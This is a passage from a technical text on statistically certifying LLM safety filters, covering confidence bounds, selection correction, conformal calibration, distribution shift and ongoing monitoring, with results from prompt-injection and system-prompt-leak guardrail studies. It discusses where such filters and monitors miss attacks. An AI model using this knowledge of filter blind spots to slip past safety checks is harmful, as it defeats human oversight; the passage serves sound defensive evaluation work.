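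A lower bound on harm cannot certify safety, because true harm rates of one in 2.4 million and 5% are both consistent with the result. A safety claim needs an upper bound, which in this experiment still came from ordinary sampling. The lower bound does prove that the model can produce a harmful response, which refutes any claim that it never will, and finding it supplies examples for further training.

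A safety filter needs the opposite bound, because its certificate depends on a lower bound on the probability of a flag. An evaluator could use the same kind of tree search to add up the probabilities of replies that count as flags. Since the Llama 2 filter is instructed to give one of two short answers, a few replies probably account for nearly all the probability, and the search could compute $p_i$ for each prompt almost exactly. It would have given Kumar and colleagues the average over their 520 prompts without 60,000 random draws, but the margin of about 4 points for a wider population of prompts would remain.

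## Keeping the bound valid after tuning the filter

Every bound so far assumes that the developer chose the filter before running any filter on the certification prompts. Developers often instead try several filters, thresholds or instructions on those prompts, keep the best one, and compute the bound from its score. That score is partly luck, so the lower bound on the clean rate comes out too high.

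It is easier to follow this by counting misses. The *miss rate* is one minus the clean rate, and its upper bound is $1-L$.

### What picking the winner does to the error rate

A filter that misses none of 300 independent prompts has a miss rate of at most $1-0.05^{1/300}$, or about 0.99%, with 95% confidence. If a developer tests 20 filters, each with a true miss rate of exactly 1%, any one of them has a $0.99^{300}=4.9\%$ chance of a perfect score. If their scores are independent, at least one of the 20 gets a perfect score 63% of the time, and the developer then falsely certifies a miss rate of at most 0.99%. Even if all 20 filters missed 1.5% of prompts, the developer would certify a rate below 1% in 19% of cases.

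Real candidate filters tend to miss the same prompts, which lowers these figures. With twenty identical filters, the 63% would fall back to 4.9%. But nobody knows in advance how much the filters' mistakes will overlap.

The *Bonferroni correction* works whatever the overlap. It divides $\delta$ equally among the $N$ candidates, just as Chen and colleagues could have divided it among their 50 prompts. Since all the bounds then hold together, the developer may pick any candidate for any reason. For a perfect score on $n$ prompts, the upper bound on misses becomes

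$$1-\left(\frac{\delta}{N}\right)^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 20 candidates and 300 prompts, the bound is about 2.0%, twice the bound for a single filter. It grows slowly with more candidates, to 3.3% for a thousand and 5.5% for a million. $N$ has to include every candidate that anyone ran on these prompts, even those abandoned early.

A threshold on a single score needs no correction if the developer fixes the maximum miss rate first. Suppose the filter gives each prompt a harm score and flags those that reach the threshold. Raising the threshold can only add misses. The developer picks the highest threshold whose upper bound on the miss rate stays within the maximum. This choice is wrong only if it lies above the threshold at which the true miss rate equals the maximum. In that case, the bound at that lower threshold was also too low, which happens with probability at most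 $\delta$. The argument fails if the developer compares thresholds and reports whichever bound looks best, because the bound at each threshold has its own chance of being too low.

### Fresh prompts, a fixed list or limited feedback

The simplest remedy is a separate certification set. The developer tunes on one set of prompts, freezes the filter, and tests it once on prompts that played no part in the tuning. The ordinary bound then applies, however many candidates the developer tried.

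Using separate prompts to choose and certify the filter can also give a better bound than the correction. With 300 prompts, a developer could use 100 to choose among the 20 candidates and 200 to certify the winner. A perfect score on the 200 would give an upper bound of 1.5%, compared with 2.0% for a perfect score on all 300 with the correction. But 100 prompts may not be enough to identify the best candidate, and if the winner does badly on the 200, the developer would need a correction to certify the runner-up on the same prompts.

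A correction over a fixed list suits a developer who has few prompts and wants to use them all. The list must be complete before the test. If the developer looks at the results and writes another filter to fix the misses, that filter depends on the certification prompts, and the correction does not cover it. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) warn in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that repeated, adaptive use of held-out data easily leads to overfitting.

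Adaptive reuse is still possible if the developer learns little from each test. One method Dwork and colleagues propose uses description length, the amount of information needed to write a result down. Suppose a developer tests ten filters in turn on a protected set, designing each one after seeing the previous result. If each result has only a few possible values, the number of filters the developer could end up testing is limited. A Bonferroni correction over all of these possible filters is valid because they could, in principle, be listed before the first test.

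| What the developer hears after each test | Filters that could come up in ten tests | Upper bound on misses for a perfect score on 300 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Pass or fail, stopping at the first pass | 10 | 1.8% |
| Pass or fail, continuing after a pass | 1,023 | 3.3% |
| The exact number of misses | about $2\times10^{22}$ | 17% |

Testing filters in turn and stopping at the first one that passes weakens the bound no more than testing a fixed list of ten, because the developer reaches a later filter only if every earlier one failed. Releasing the exact score, rather than only whether the filter passed, makes this guarantee nearly worthless.

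### CPS: a fixed list of system prompts

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) applies these ideas to filters made from general chat models. Such a filter consists of a model and a *system prompt*, the standing instruction that specifies what to block. Many hosted models return a verdict without a score, so the developer has no threshold to adjust and can tune only the instruction.

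The developer chooses a target, such as missing at most 10% of attacks, and looks for the instruction that meets it while passing the most safe inputs. Jawad and colleagues divide their data at random into 20% for training, 60% for certification and 20% for a final test. They set $\delta$ at 0.10, so their certificates have 90% confidence.

Their simpler procedure, CPS (certified prompt search), generates 20 instructions by running an existing prompt optimizer on 20 random resamples of the training data. It then runs all 20 on the certification set and computes a one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound on each instruction's miss rate, with failure probability $\delta/N=0.005$. An instruction qualifies if its bound is within the target, and CPS returns the qualifying instruction that passes the most safe certification examples. If none qualifies, CPS *abstains* and returns nothing.

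The correction matters most when the certification set is small. For a 10% target, the exact bound allows these numbers of misses:

| Dataset | Attacks in the certification set | Misses allowed for one instruction fixed in advance | Misses allowed for each of 20 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 903 | 78 (8.6%) | 67 (7.4%) |
| Deepset | 149 | 9 (6.0%) | 5 (3.4%) |

A team should abstain when the search fails. If it then generates 20 more instructions and tests them on the same certification set, the list has 40 entries, and the team should have used $\delta/40$ from the start. The team can relax the target after abstaining, because all 20 original upper bounds hold simultaneously and can be compared with any target.

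### CRISP: an adaptive search with a protected set

CPS can only return instructions that its optimizer wrote. The other procedure, CRISP, starts from one hand-written instruction and improves it in up to 20 rounds. In each round, a language model loosens the certified instruction that passes the most safe training examples and tightens the uncertified one that misses the fewest training attacks. The model receives a few mistakes from the training set but nothing from the certification set.

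The search does use the certification attacks to decide which instructions qualify, so it needs a limit on what it learns from them. CRISP adapts a method called Guess-and-Check from *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019). For each new instruction, the method works as follows:

1. It computes an upper bound on misses from the *training* attacks. If this guess is above the target, it rejects the instruction without touching the certification set.
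2. Otherwise, it computes the same kind of bound from the certification attacks. If the training bound is the higher of the two, it releases the training bound, and the search learns only that the check succeeded.
3. If the check fails, it releases the miss rate on the certification attacks, rounded down to a coarse grid, plus a margin that more than makes up for the rounding. It also records a failure.
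4. When the margin no longer leaves room for any rounding, it ends the search.

The proof counts possible histories, as in the ten-filter example. With the training data and the rewriting model's random choices held fixed, the next instruction depends only on the answers so far. One could therefore draw a tree of every instruction that the search might reach before looking at a single certification attack. Each instruction in the tree gets a share of $\delta$. After $i$ checks, $f$ of which failed, that share is

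$$\beta=\frac{\delta\,c_i\,c_f}{\binom{i}{f}\,G_1G_2\cdots G_f},\qquad c_j=\frac{6}{\pi^2(j+1)^2},$$

where $G_1,\dots,G_f$ are the numbers of grid values that each failed check could have released. The denominator allows for all the histories with the same $i$ and $f$. The weights $c_j$ add up to 1 over all $j$, so the shares never exceed $\delta$ in total, however long the search runs.

Keeping the bound valid after tuning makes it wider. For the 20th check after 19 successes, with $\delta=0.05$ and no misses on 300 protected prompts, the upper bound on misses is 3.3%, compared with 2.0% for a fixed list of 20. Small training sets are a second problem, because an instruction must first qualify on the training attacks. With Deepset's 58 training attacks, a 10% target and $\delta=0.10$, the formula rejects even an instruction with a perfect training score once the method has made four checks.

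### Miss rates and safe inputs passed

Jawad and colleagues tested both procedures on four datasets. BIPIA contains documents with hidden instructions meant to hijack a model, and Deepset contains direct attempts by users to do the same. In the other two, the filter screens a model's responses for leaks of a confidential system prompt or of private information. The table shows results on the final test split with OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini as the filter.

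| Dataset | Attacks for certification / final test | Target miss rate | CPS: attacks missed / safe inputs passed | CRISP: attacks missed / safe inputs passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA | 903 / 294 | 10% | abstained | 1% / 78% |
| BIPIA | 903 / 294 | 20% | abstained | 14% / 85% |
| BIPIA | 903 / 294 | 30% | 17% / 86% | 18% / 89% |
| Deepset | 149 / 55 | 10% | abstained | 4% / 94% |
| Deepset | 149 / 55 | 20% | 9% / 99% | 5% / 99% |
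| Deepset | 149 / 55 | 30% | 15% / 100% | 9% / 100% |
| System-prompt leaks | 140 / 52 | 30% | 21% / 78% | 8% / 60% |
| Private information | 889 / 306 | 30% | 15% / 97% | 22% / 96% |

Every certified instruction met its target on the test split, including those for an older filter model, gpt-4o-mini. The small test splits are weak evidence by themselves. On Deepset, the filter missed 2 of 55 attacks, a miss rate of 4% with a 95% upper bound of 11%, so the claim that the rate is at most 10% depends on the certification set.

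Meeting a strict target can mean blocking many safe documents. On BIPIA, the hand-written starting instruction missed 38% of attacks and blocked 7% of safe documents. CRISP's instruction for the 10% target blocked 22% of safe documents. With gpt-4o-mini at the same target, CRISP's instruction blocked 42%, while CPS found one that met the target and blocked only 16%. So CRISP's advantage is that it more often finds an instruction it can certify. It did so in all 12 prompt-injection settings, while CPS abstained in four.

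To check the guarantee, Jawad and colleagues redrew the BIPIA data 50 times and reran CRISP with gpt-4o-mini each time. At a 20% target, it abstained once and met the target in the other 49 runs, with an average miss rate of 9%. At a 30% target, it met the target in all 50 runs, with an average miss rate of 15%. These results suggest that the bounds are very cautious and that the filter therefore blocks more safe inputs than necessary. The runs support the guarantee less strongly than 50 fresh samples would, because each drew 600 attacks from the same pool of about 1,500.

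A team that runs CRISP separately for several targets also has to account for all of those runs. Each has a 10% failure probability, so if the team runs three and keeps the one it prefers, the combined failure probability could be as high as 30%.

The certificates cover attacks drawn from the same source as the certification data. To get the clean rate for erase-and-check, a developer would run the same procedures on unaltered harmful prompts instead of attacks. Theorem 1 would then extend the result to every suffix of up to $d$ tokens.

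### Conformal calibration

If a filter gives each prompt a score, the developer can set the threshold by *conformal calibration*, which uses only the ranking of the scores. For example, a developer with 300 harmful prompts who wants to catch 90% of new ones computes $0.9\times301=270.9$, rounds up to 271, and sets the threshold so that the filter just catches 271 of the 300. A new harmful prompt from the same source is equally likely to fall in any of the 301 places in the combined ranking, so the filter catches it with probability at least 271/301, or 90.03%.

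*Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) applies this method to attacks that span several turns of a conversation. Its filter updates a score after each turn and ends the conversation when the score falls to a threshold. For calibration, the paper reduces each attack conversation to one number, the lowest score it reaches by the time of the first unsafe response. A threshold at or above that number stops the attack in time, so the ranking argument applies to whole conversations even though the turns within each one depend on each other.

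Their theorem requires the developer to choose the score independently of the calibration conversations. Trying several scores on those conversations and keeping the best would bring back the selection problem. Developers can still combine two scores safely. If the filter stops when *either* score reaches its threshold, each can keep the 90% target. If it stops only when *both* do, it fails whenever either one is late, so each needs a 95% target, by the same Bonferroni correction as before.

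The guarantee is weaker than a confidence bound in that the 90% is an average over calibration sets as well as over new attacks, and a developer has only one calibration set. If the conversations are independent and no scores tie, the calibrated filter's true detection rate follows a Beta(271, 30) distribution across calibration sets, with a standard deviation of 1.7 percentage points. The table gives the spread for this case and for three calibration sizes from the Conf-Guard experiments.

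| Calibration attacks | Average detection rate | Standard deviation | Chance that the filter catches under 90% | One filter in 20 catches less than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 93.8% | 5.9 points | 21% | 82% |
| 60 | 90.2% | 3.8 points | 44% | 83% |
| 300 | 90.0% | 1.7 points | 47% | 87% |
| 416 | 90.2% | 1.5 points | 44% | 88% |

Zhang and colleagues found that the guarantee held with as few as 15 calibration conversations, and that results with 60 were very close to those with all 416. This is true on average, but a company that calibrates on 60 conversations has a much higher risk of getting a poor threshold than one that uses all 416. The error bands in the paper's plots don't show this risk because they reflect only variation in the test data.

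A certificate for one particular filter should instead set the threshold with the Clopper-Pearson bound. To show with 95% confidence that the filter catches at least 90% of attacks, the threshold must catch 279 of the 300 calibration attacks, not 271. No further correction is needed because the threshold is on a single score, as argued earlier. The stricter threshold will stop more harmless conversations.

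How many more harmless conversations the filter stops depends on how well the score separates them from attacks. When Zhang and colleagues allowed Conf-Guard to stop 5% of harmless conversations, between 3.4% and 47.2% of attacks still produced an unsafe response, depending on the dataset. The highest rate was for human-written attacks on a model instructed to be compliant. On that dataset, 23.6% of attacks still succeeded when the filter stopped 12.4% of harmless conversations, so a 90% guarantee would require stopping an even larger share of harmless conversations.

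### What the DistilBERT filter had already seen

The 120 AdvBench prompts in the DistilBERT test were separate from the 400 that Kumar and colleagues used for training and validation. The instructions in their code repository give the score on this test as 99%, not 100%. If that means one miss, the 95% lower bound on the clean rate falls from 97.5% to 96.1%.

Kumar and colleagues trained a different filter for each of the three modes, because the shortened safe prompts in the training data depend on the mode. This also creates a small selection effect. The 97.5% bound applies to any one of the filters if it had a perfect score. For the bounds on all three to hold together, the corrected figure is 96.6%.

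The split is a bigger concern. Both parts come from one list, and Golchin and Wetter found that only about 11% of its prompts have no close match elsewhere in the list. If the split was random, a test prompt with a single close match had a 77% chance (400/519) of having that match in the training data. On average, at least 82 of the 120 test prompts would then closely match a training prompt. A filter that recognized only near-copies of its training prompts would flag those 82 and score 68%, but it would be useless against new requests.

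The 97.5% bound could still hold for new prompts from the process that produced AdvBench, because many of those would also resemble the training data. It is much less informative about requests that are not rewordings of ones in the training data, because only 13 to 38 of the test prompts would be evidence about those. A perfect score on so few prompts gives a lower bound of 79% to 92%, even if the prompts are independent of each other.

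Splitting the prompts by cluster would test this. The evaluator groups the 520 prompts by the request they share, randomly assigns whole groups to training or testing, and retrains the filter from scratch. No test prompt then makes the same request as a training prompt. If the score drops from 100% to 90%, about ten points of the original result came from training on prompts similar to the test prompts.

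Such a test would have limited precision. If each of the 207 prompts left after deduplication represents one group, holding out the same share as before would put about 48 groups in the test. With one prompt scored per group, a perfect result would give a lower bound of 93.9%. The evaluator could rotate the groups so that each serves as test data once, but this would produce several filters trained on overlapping data. The exact bound would not apply to their combined score, though the score would still be a useful check on the training method.

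All the harmful examples came from AdvBench and all the safe ones from ChatGPT, so even with a split by cluster, a filter could score well by learning to tell the two sources apart. Only a test on harmful prompts from another source would reveal this.

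## Carrying the bound over to prompts from another source

A lower confidence bound accounts only for random sampling error, because its formula uses just the number of prompts and the number of flags. It does not account for *distribution shift*, a difference between the prompts tested and those that come up in use.

Collecting more prompts from the same source doesn't make the bound apply to another source. If AdvBench had 52,000 independent prompts and the Llama 2 filter flagged the same share of them, the lower bound would rise from 89.7% to 91.7%, but it would still apply only to AdvBench-like requests. The household assistant's filter flags only prompts containing "presents", so it would score 100% on any number of prompts from a family that always uses that word. No amount of data from that family would reveal that the filter catches nothing in a family that says "gifts".

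Even a careful attempt to sample the same source again can produce a shift. Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, cite a study by Benjamin Recht and colleagues, who built new test sets for two standard image benchmarks by following the original procedures. Accuracy on the new test sets was 3% to 15% lower than the published figures for one benchmark and more than 11% lower for the other.

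To carry the bound $L$ over to a new source, the evaluator must assume a limit on how much the two sources differ. In the examples below, $L=0.897$ is the exact 95% bound for the Llama 2 filter, and $p'$ is the clean rate on prompts from the new source.

### Three assumptions and the bounds they give

The simplest assumption is that most of the new prompts come from the old population and a share $\lambda$ comes from somewhere unknown. If the filter flags the unknown prompts at rate $r$, then

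$$p'=(1-\lambda)p+\lambda r\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)p\;\ge\;(1-\lambda)L,$$

because $r$ cannot be below zero. With $\lambda=0.1$ the bound is 0.807. Only the last step can fail, so the failure probability is still $\delta$.

Sometimes the evaluator can estimate $\lambda$ without knowing anything about the filter. AdvBench is in English. Suppose 20 of 300 harmful prompts from a service are in other languages. If the evaluator allots half of $\delta$ to each of the two estimates, $\lambda$ is at most 10.1% and $L$ drops to 89.2%, so the new clean rate is at least $0.899\times0.892$, or 80.2%. This bound still assumes that the English prompts are like those in AdvBench, which may well be false.

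A weaker assumption limits the *total variation distance*, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two populations give to any one set of prompts. The prompts that the filter flags are one such set. If the distance is at most $t$, their probability can fall by at most $t$, so

$$p'\;\ge\;p-t\;\ge\;L-t.$$

With $t=0.1$, the bound is 0.797. This is slightly lower than the mixture's bound of 0.807 because the prompts that disappear might all be ones the filter used to catch. In the mixture, the unknown prompts replace caught and missed prompts in proportion to their original shares.

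The *Kullback-Leibler divergence* compares how common each prompt is in the two populations. It takes the logarithm of the ratio and averages it over the new population $P'$:

$$D=\sum_x P'(x)\ln\frac{P'(x)}{P(x)}.$$

Sorting the prompts into two groups, flagged and missed, can only reduce this number. A limit $\rho$ on the divergence between the populations therefore also limits how far the clean rate can move. Cauchois and colleagues use this argument to reduce the problem to a single yes-or-no event. The lowest clean rate compatible with the limit is the smallest $q$ for which

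$$q\ln\frac{q}{L}+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-L}\;\le\;\rho.$$

For a limit of $\rho=0.05$, the answer is 0.789. In this worst case, the share of prompts that the filter misses about doubles, from 10.3% of the population to 21.1%, and the mix within each group stays the same.

| Assumed limit | Unknown share $\lambda$ | Total variation $t$ | Kullback-Leibler $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 88.8% | 88.7% | 85.2% |
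| 0.05 | 85.2% | 84.7% | 78.9% |
| 0.1 | 80.7% | 79.7% | 73.9% |
| 0.2 | 71.8% | 69.7% | 66.2% |
| 0.5 | 44.9% | 39.7% | 49.9% |

The columns use different scales, so a low figure in the last column does not make that assumption the more cautious one.

### Measuring the distance between two sources of text

All three bounds are exact, but each requires a number that evaluators seldom know. Two samples of a few hundred prompts share almost no identical texts, even when they come from the same source, so evaluators cannot distinguish a small shift from a complete one by counting texts. If the two sources really have no texts in common, the total variation distance is one and the Kullback-Leibler divergence is infinite, as Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022) point out in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*. In that case, the bounds based on these two measures guarantee nothing.

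Comparing a summary of each prompt instead, such as its topic or length, doesn't give the upper bound on the distance that the certificate requires. Summarizing the prompts can shrink the distance but not increase it, for the same reason that this is true of sorting them into flagged and missed. If the distance between the topics is 0.05, the distance between the texts is at least 0.05 and could be larger.

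Kumar and his co-authors use the *Wasserstein distance*, which works even when the two sources don't overlap. It measures how far inputs have to move, on average, to turn one population into the other. They prove that if a model adds random noise to every input, its accuracy changes by at most a known function of this distance. For images, the distance can represent a change in color or brightness. Text has no equally natural scale, since one changed word can make a harmless prompt harmful. The method would also require a different filter, and would still depend on an assumed value for the distance.

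Cauchois and colleagues call the choice of limit a longstanding problem. They offer a way to estimate a plausible amount of shift from the data, but describe it as heuristic.

The bounds are more useful when worked backward from the clean rate a service needs. If it needs at least 80% and starts from 89.7%, it can tolerate an unknown share of 10.8%, a total variation distance of 0.097 or a Kullback-Leibler divergence of 0.041. People who know the service can then debate whether the unknown share could be as large as 10.8%. If a tenth of its users write in a language that the test left out, they alone use up nearly all of that allowance.

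### Reweighting by category

A change in the mix of topics is easier to handle, because people can label topics and count them. The mix can greatly affect the clean rate. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 19 filters on unsafe content from eight domains. One filter, WildGuard, caught 88.3% of the unsafe examples from online communities but only 50.3% of those about writing code. Its clean rate would be 84.5% if nine in ten harmful prompts were of the community kind and the rest were about code, but 54.1% if the proportions were reversed.

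If category $c$ makes up a share $w_c$ of the new population and the filter's clean rate within it is $p_c$, then

$$p'=\sum_c w_c\,p_c\;\ge\;\sum_c w_c\,L_c.$$

With $k$ categories, each $L_c$ needs a failure probability of $\delta/k$ so that all the bounds hold at once. Suppose that, of the 520 test prompts, the filter flagged 250 of the 260 about fraud and 228 of the 260 about weapons. The bounds are then 93.0% for fraud and 83.1% for weapons. For a service where 90% of harmful prompts are about weapons and the rest are about fraud, the reweighted bound is 84.1%. The uncorrected bound of 89.7% would be too high, since even the reweighted point estimate is 88.5%.

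*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) proposes the same kind of weighting for benchmark results, because a 1% failure rate means far more failures in a common category than in a rare one.

Reweighting is justified when the filter does equally well on old and new prompts *within* each category. It corrects for a larger share of weapons prompts, but not for weapons prompts written in a new style. Any category missing from the test has to be treated as unknown and assigned a clean rate of zero. The weights have to come from a sample of real use that people sorted by the same rules as the test prompts, and if that sample is small, the weights need their own error allowance.

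Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, call assumptions of this type unverifiable and often unrealistic. In their example of medical diagnosis, an epidemic changes how common a disease is, but mutations and vaccines may change its symptoms at the same time. Harmful requests could easily change in both ways too, and an evaluator without labeled prompts from the new source cannot check whether they have.

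Finer categories make the assumption more plausible but leave fewer test prompts in each. At the extreme, each prompt gets its own weight. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, trained a model to tell old prompts from new ones using the safety filter's internal representation of each text, then used the model's odds as weights. For three of the four filters, the model separated the two sets perfectly. Every old prompt then received the same minimum weight, and no error message appeared.

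Compressing the representations to 32 dimensions improved the results on one kind of shift. But all of Leong's old prompts were harmless and all the new ones counted as harmful, so the experiment is a poor guide to reweighting one set of harmful prompts to match another.

### How large real shifts have been

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, ran ten filters on 1,445 prompts, 1,300 from public datasets and 145 new. Qwen3Guard-8B, the filter with the best overall score, was right on 91.0% of the public prompts and 33.8% of the new ones. Young gives a sampling error of about 8 points for the new set, so chance cannot explain the 57-point gap.

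These figures are accuracies on a mixture of harmful and safe prompts, and the share of safe prompts fell from 500 of the 1,300 public prompts to 10 of the 145 new ones. A filter that lets nearly everything through would lose accuracy from this change alone. Young also reports each filter's overall accuracy on harmful prompts, so this effect can be separated from changes in how well the filter classifies prompts. The ranges below cover every possible result on the ten safe prompts.

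| Filter | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

The reported 26-point drop for LlamaGuard-3-8B comes almost entirely from the change in mixture, since the model caught about a fifth of harmful prompts in both sets. Qwen3Guard-8B did catch a smaller share of the harmful prompts in the new set. If its 800 public harmful prompts had been an independent sample, the exact 95% lower bound on that share would have been at least 87.8%, but it caught at most 36% of the new ones. No believable value of $\lambda$ or $t$ chosen in advance would have covered that gap.

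The result does not show how well any filter would work in ordinary use. Young wrote the new prompts and acknowledges a possible bias toward styles that seemed likely to succeed. The filters may have done well on the public prompts because their training data included some of those prompts, though Young could not confirm this. Golchin and Wetter found that rewording benchmark requests sharply changed how often models refused them.

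*Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (Shen, 2026) shows the same failure in a question-answering procedure that used exact bounds. Shen had small models state their confidence in each answer. The model answers alone when its confidence is above a threshold, and a person takes over when it is below. Shen used 200 questions to set the threshold and a Clopper-Pearson bound to certify that the model would be wrong on at most 20% of the questions it answered alone.

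Shen then applied thresholds chosen on ARC, a set of school science questions, to TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers exploit common misconceptions. All five models tested exceeded the 20% limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. The exact bound had certified only two of the five on ARC, and those two exceeded the limit by 1.3 and 10.8 points. This was a severe shift, since TruthfulQA is designed to be hard in a way that ARC is not.

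Testing afresh on 200 TruthfulQA questions let Shen certify a new threshold for one model, Qwen2.5-14B. With that threshold, the model answered 43.6% of the test questions by itself and got 14.2% of those wrong. The procedure certified no threshold on TruthfulQA for the other ten models, which is the right outcome when the evidence is too weak.

### Sampling prompts from use

The reliable way to get a bound for a new source is to collect harmful prompts from that source, run the filter on them and recompute $L$. Theorem 1 then extends the new bound to attacked prompts, as before.

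Recent prompts from the service itself are the best ones to test on. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They had a new model write the next reply in real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, then used the results to predict how often the new model would misbehave after release. The predictions were off by an average factor of 1.75 with recent conversations and 2.44 with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024.

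Misbehavior rates also drifted over the life of a single model, often by more than they changed from one model to the next. Some of that drift may come from changes to the system prompt rather than to the traffic, but it still suggests that last year's sample may come from a different source than today's prompts.

Williams and colleagues left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who had not agreed to share their data, and they say that their results best represent the remaining traffic. A certificate likewise applies only to the kind of traffic that was tested. If the excluded traffic contains 10% of a service's harmful prompts, the bound for the whole service is $0.9L$ unless someone tests the excluded traffic too.

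The hardest part is finding the harmful prompts that the filter missed, because they are scattered among many harmless ones. Flagged prompts are easy to collect. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 1,000 of them harmful, and the filter catches 920 of these and wrongly flags about 30,000 harmless ones. The roughly 969,000 unflagged prompts then include 80 harmful ones, or about one in 12,000.

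If reviewers read 3,000 of the unflagged prompts, there is a 78% chance that they find nothing harmful. That result would still be compatible with a harmful rate of 0.1% among the unflagged prompts, which would mean up to 967 missed prompts and a clean rate as low as 49%. To show that the clean rate is at least 90%, the reviewers would have to read about 28,400 unflagged prompts without finding a harmful one. A sample of that size has about a 90% chance of containing at least one, in which case they would have to read more.

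Lawyers who search large document collections face the same difficulty. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, notes that a small sample of the rejected documents can make a search look perfect when it isn't. People who evaluate their own search and report only the point estimate therefore have a reason to keep the sample small. Webber's preferred intervals are accurate on average over many cases, but for a certificate it is safer to compute exact bounds for the flagged and unflagged prompts separately and divide $\delta$ between them.

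Webber also notes that dividing the documents into groups improves the estimate if the groups differ in their share of relevant documents, and that sampling more heavily from groups with an intermediate share improves it further. A service could form such groups by using a second filter, or a model that predicts the first filter's errors, to pick out suspicious unflagged prompts. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tested such error predictors on data they had not seen. They did better than trusting the filter, but the gain depended on the filter, with one type of predictor improving accuracy by 14.4 percentage points for one filter and by only 1.2 for another.

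This finds misses quickly and improves the estimate, but does little for the guaranteed bound, which depends on how many unsuspicious prompts people have read. Suppose the second filter marks 1% of the unflagged prompts as suspicious, and reviewers read them all and find 60 of the 80 misses. If they also read 3,000 of the unmarked prompts and find no misses, the unmarked prompts could still contain about 960 misses, and the lower bound is 47%.

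### Repeated checks

*Time-uniform central limit theory and asymptotic confidence sequences* (2021) points out that an ordinary bound requires a sample size fixed in advance. A team therefore cannot recompute the bound after every new label and act on the best value so far.

A team with a short schedule of checks can divide $\delta$ among them, so that all the bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. With eight quarterly checks over two years, each uses $\delta/8$. A result of 478 out of 520 then gives a lower bound of 88.5%, slightly below the 89.7% that a single check using all of $\delta$ would give.

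A team that labels prompts continuously needs a *confidence sequence*, a series of bounds that are all valid at once with probability $1-\delta$, however often anyone looks and whenever they stop. Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, give several constructions. A simple one of this type takes each candidate clean rate $\theta$ and compares how well all possible rates explain the results, on average, with how well $\theta$ does:

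$$M_n(\theta)=\frac{\int_0^1 u^{X}(1-u)^{n-X}\,du}{\theta^{X}(1-\theta)^{n-X}}.$$

Here $X$ is the number of flags in the first $n$ prompts. If $\theta$ is the true rate, this ratio starts at 1, and its expected value after the next prompt always equals its current value. *Ville's inequality* states that such a ratio has a chance of at most $\delta$ of *ever* reaching $1/\delta$. The team can therefore rule out every $\theta$ whose ratio is $1/\delta$ or more, and the lowest rate left is the bound. For a perfect score the integral equals $1/(n+1)$, so

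$$L_n=\left(\frac{\delta}{n+1}\right)^{1/n}.$$

After 120 clean passes, the bound is 93.7%, compared with 97.5% for a test of fixed size. For 478 flags out of 520, it is 86.9%, compared with 89.7%. Howard and colleagues report that well-tuned versions give intervals less than twice as wide as ordinary ones.

If the clean rate drifts, the pooled results in a confidence sequence describe its average since monitoring began, not its current rate. Suppose a filter catches 95% of the first 10,000 harmful prompts and 80% of the next 1,000. The running average is still 93.6%. A certificate for current prompts needs a recent sample, so dividing $\delta$ among the checks and using fresh prompts for each is usually the better choice.

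### Deciding in advance when the certificate lapses

Podkopaev and Ramdas give a rule for raising an alarm when the miss rate has risen by more than the team will tolerate. The team fixes this tolerance first. It then computes an upper bound on the miss rate in the original test and a running lower bound on the miss rate in use, allowing each bound an error probability of $\delta/2$. It raises the alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than the tolerance. The chance of ever raising a false alarm is at most $\delta$. The rule allows labels to arrive late or in batches.

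This rule suits a team that wants to avoid needless interruptions, but the absence of an alarm is not enough to renew a certificate. Suppose the certified lower bound on the clean rate is 85%, and the team tests 300 new, independent harmful prompts at 95% confidence.

| Misses out of 300 | What the test establishes |
|---|---|
| 34 or fewer | The clean rate is at least 85% |
| 35 to 55 | Neither conclusion |
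| 56 or more | The clean rate is below 85% |

The certificate should lapse on a set date unless a fresh lower bound supports the claim. If the team instead waited for proof of failure, it would keep the certificate after 55 misses, when the observed clean rate is 81.7%. The team has to choose the date, the sample size and the required bound before seeing any results, so that it can't postpone the test or lower the requirement if the results are bad.

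Some events should trigger a new test before that date, such as a change in the filter's scores, which a team can detect without labels. Leong compared the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference set and detected 86.8% of simulated shifts. But most of the shifted prompts were harmful and the reference prompts were harmless, so the experiment tested whether the monitor could detect a change in scores, not a drop in the filter's accuracy. On more varied traffic, false alarms became 5.4 times as frequent until Leong recalibrated the monitor. An alarm is a good reason to label a new sample early, but the scheduled test is still needed if no alarm occurs.

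Any update to the filter, or to a model that supplies its input, should end the certificate immediately. *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* (2026) simulated updates by slightly altering the embeddings that a fixed safety classifier received. Alterations smaller than 0.01 did little harm, but with alterations larger than 0.02 the classifier did hardly better than chance. Real updates may be less harmful than the simulated ones, but the margin is so narrow that a team cannot assume a small update leaves the clean rate unchanged.

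## Allowing for an attacker who picks the prompt and tries again

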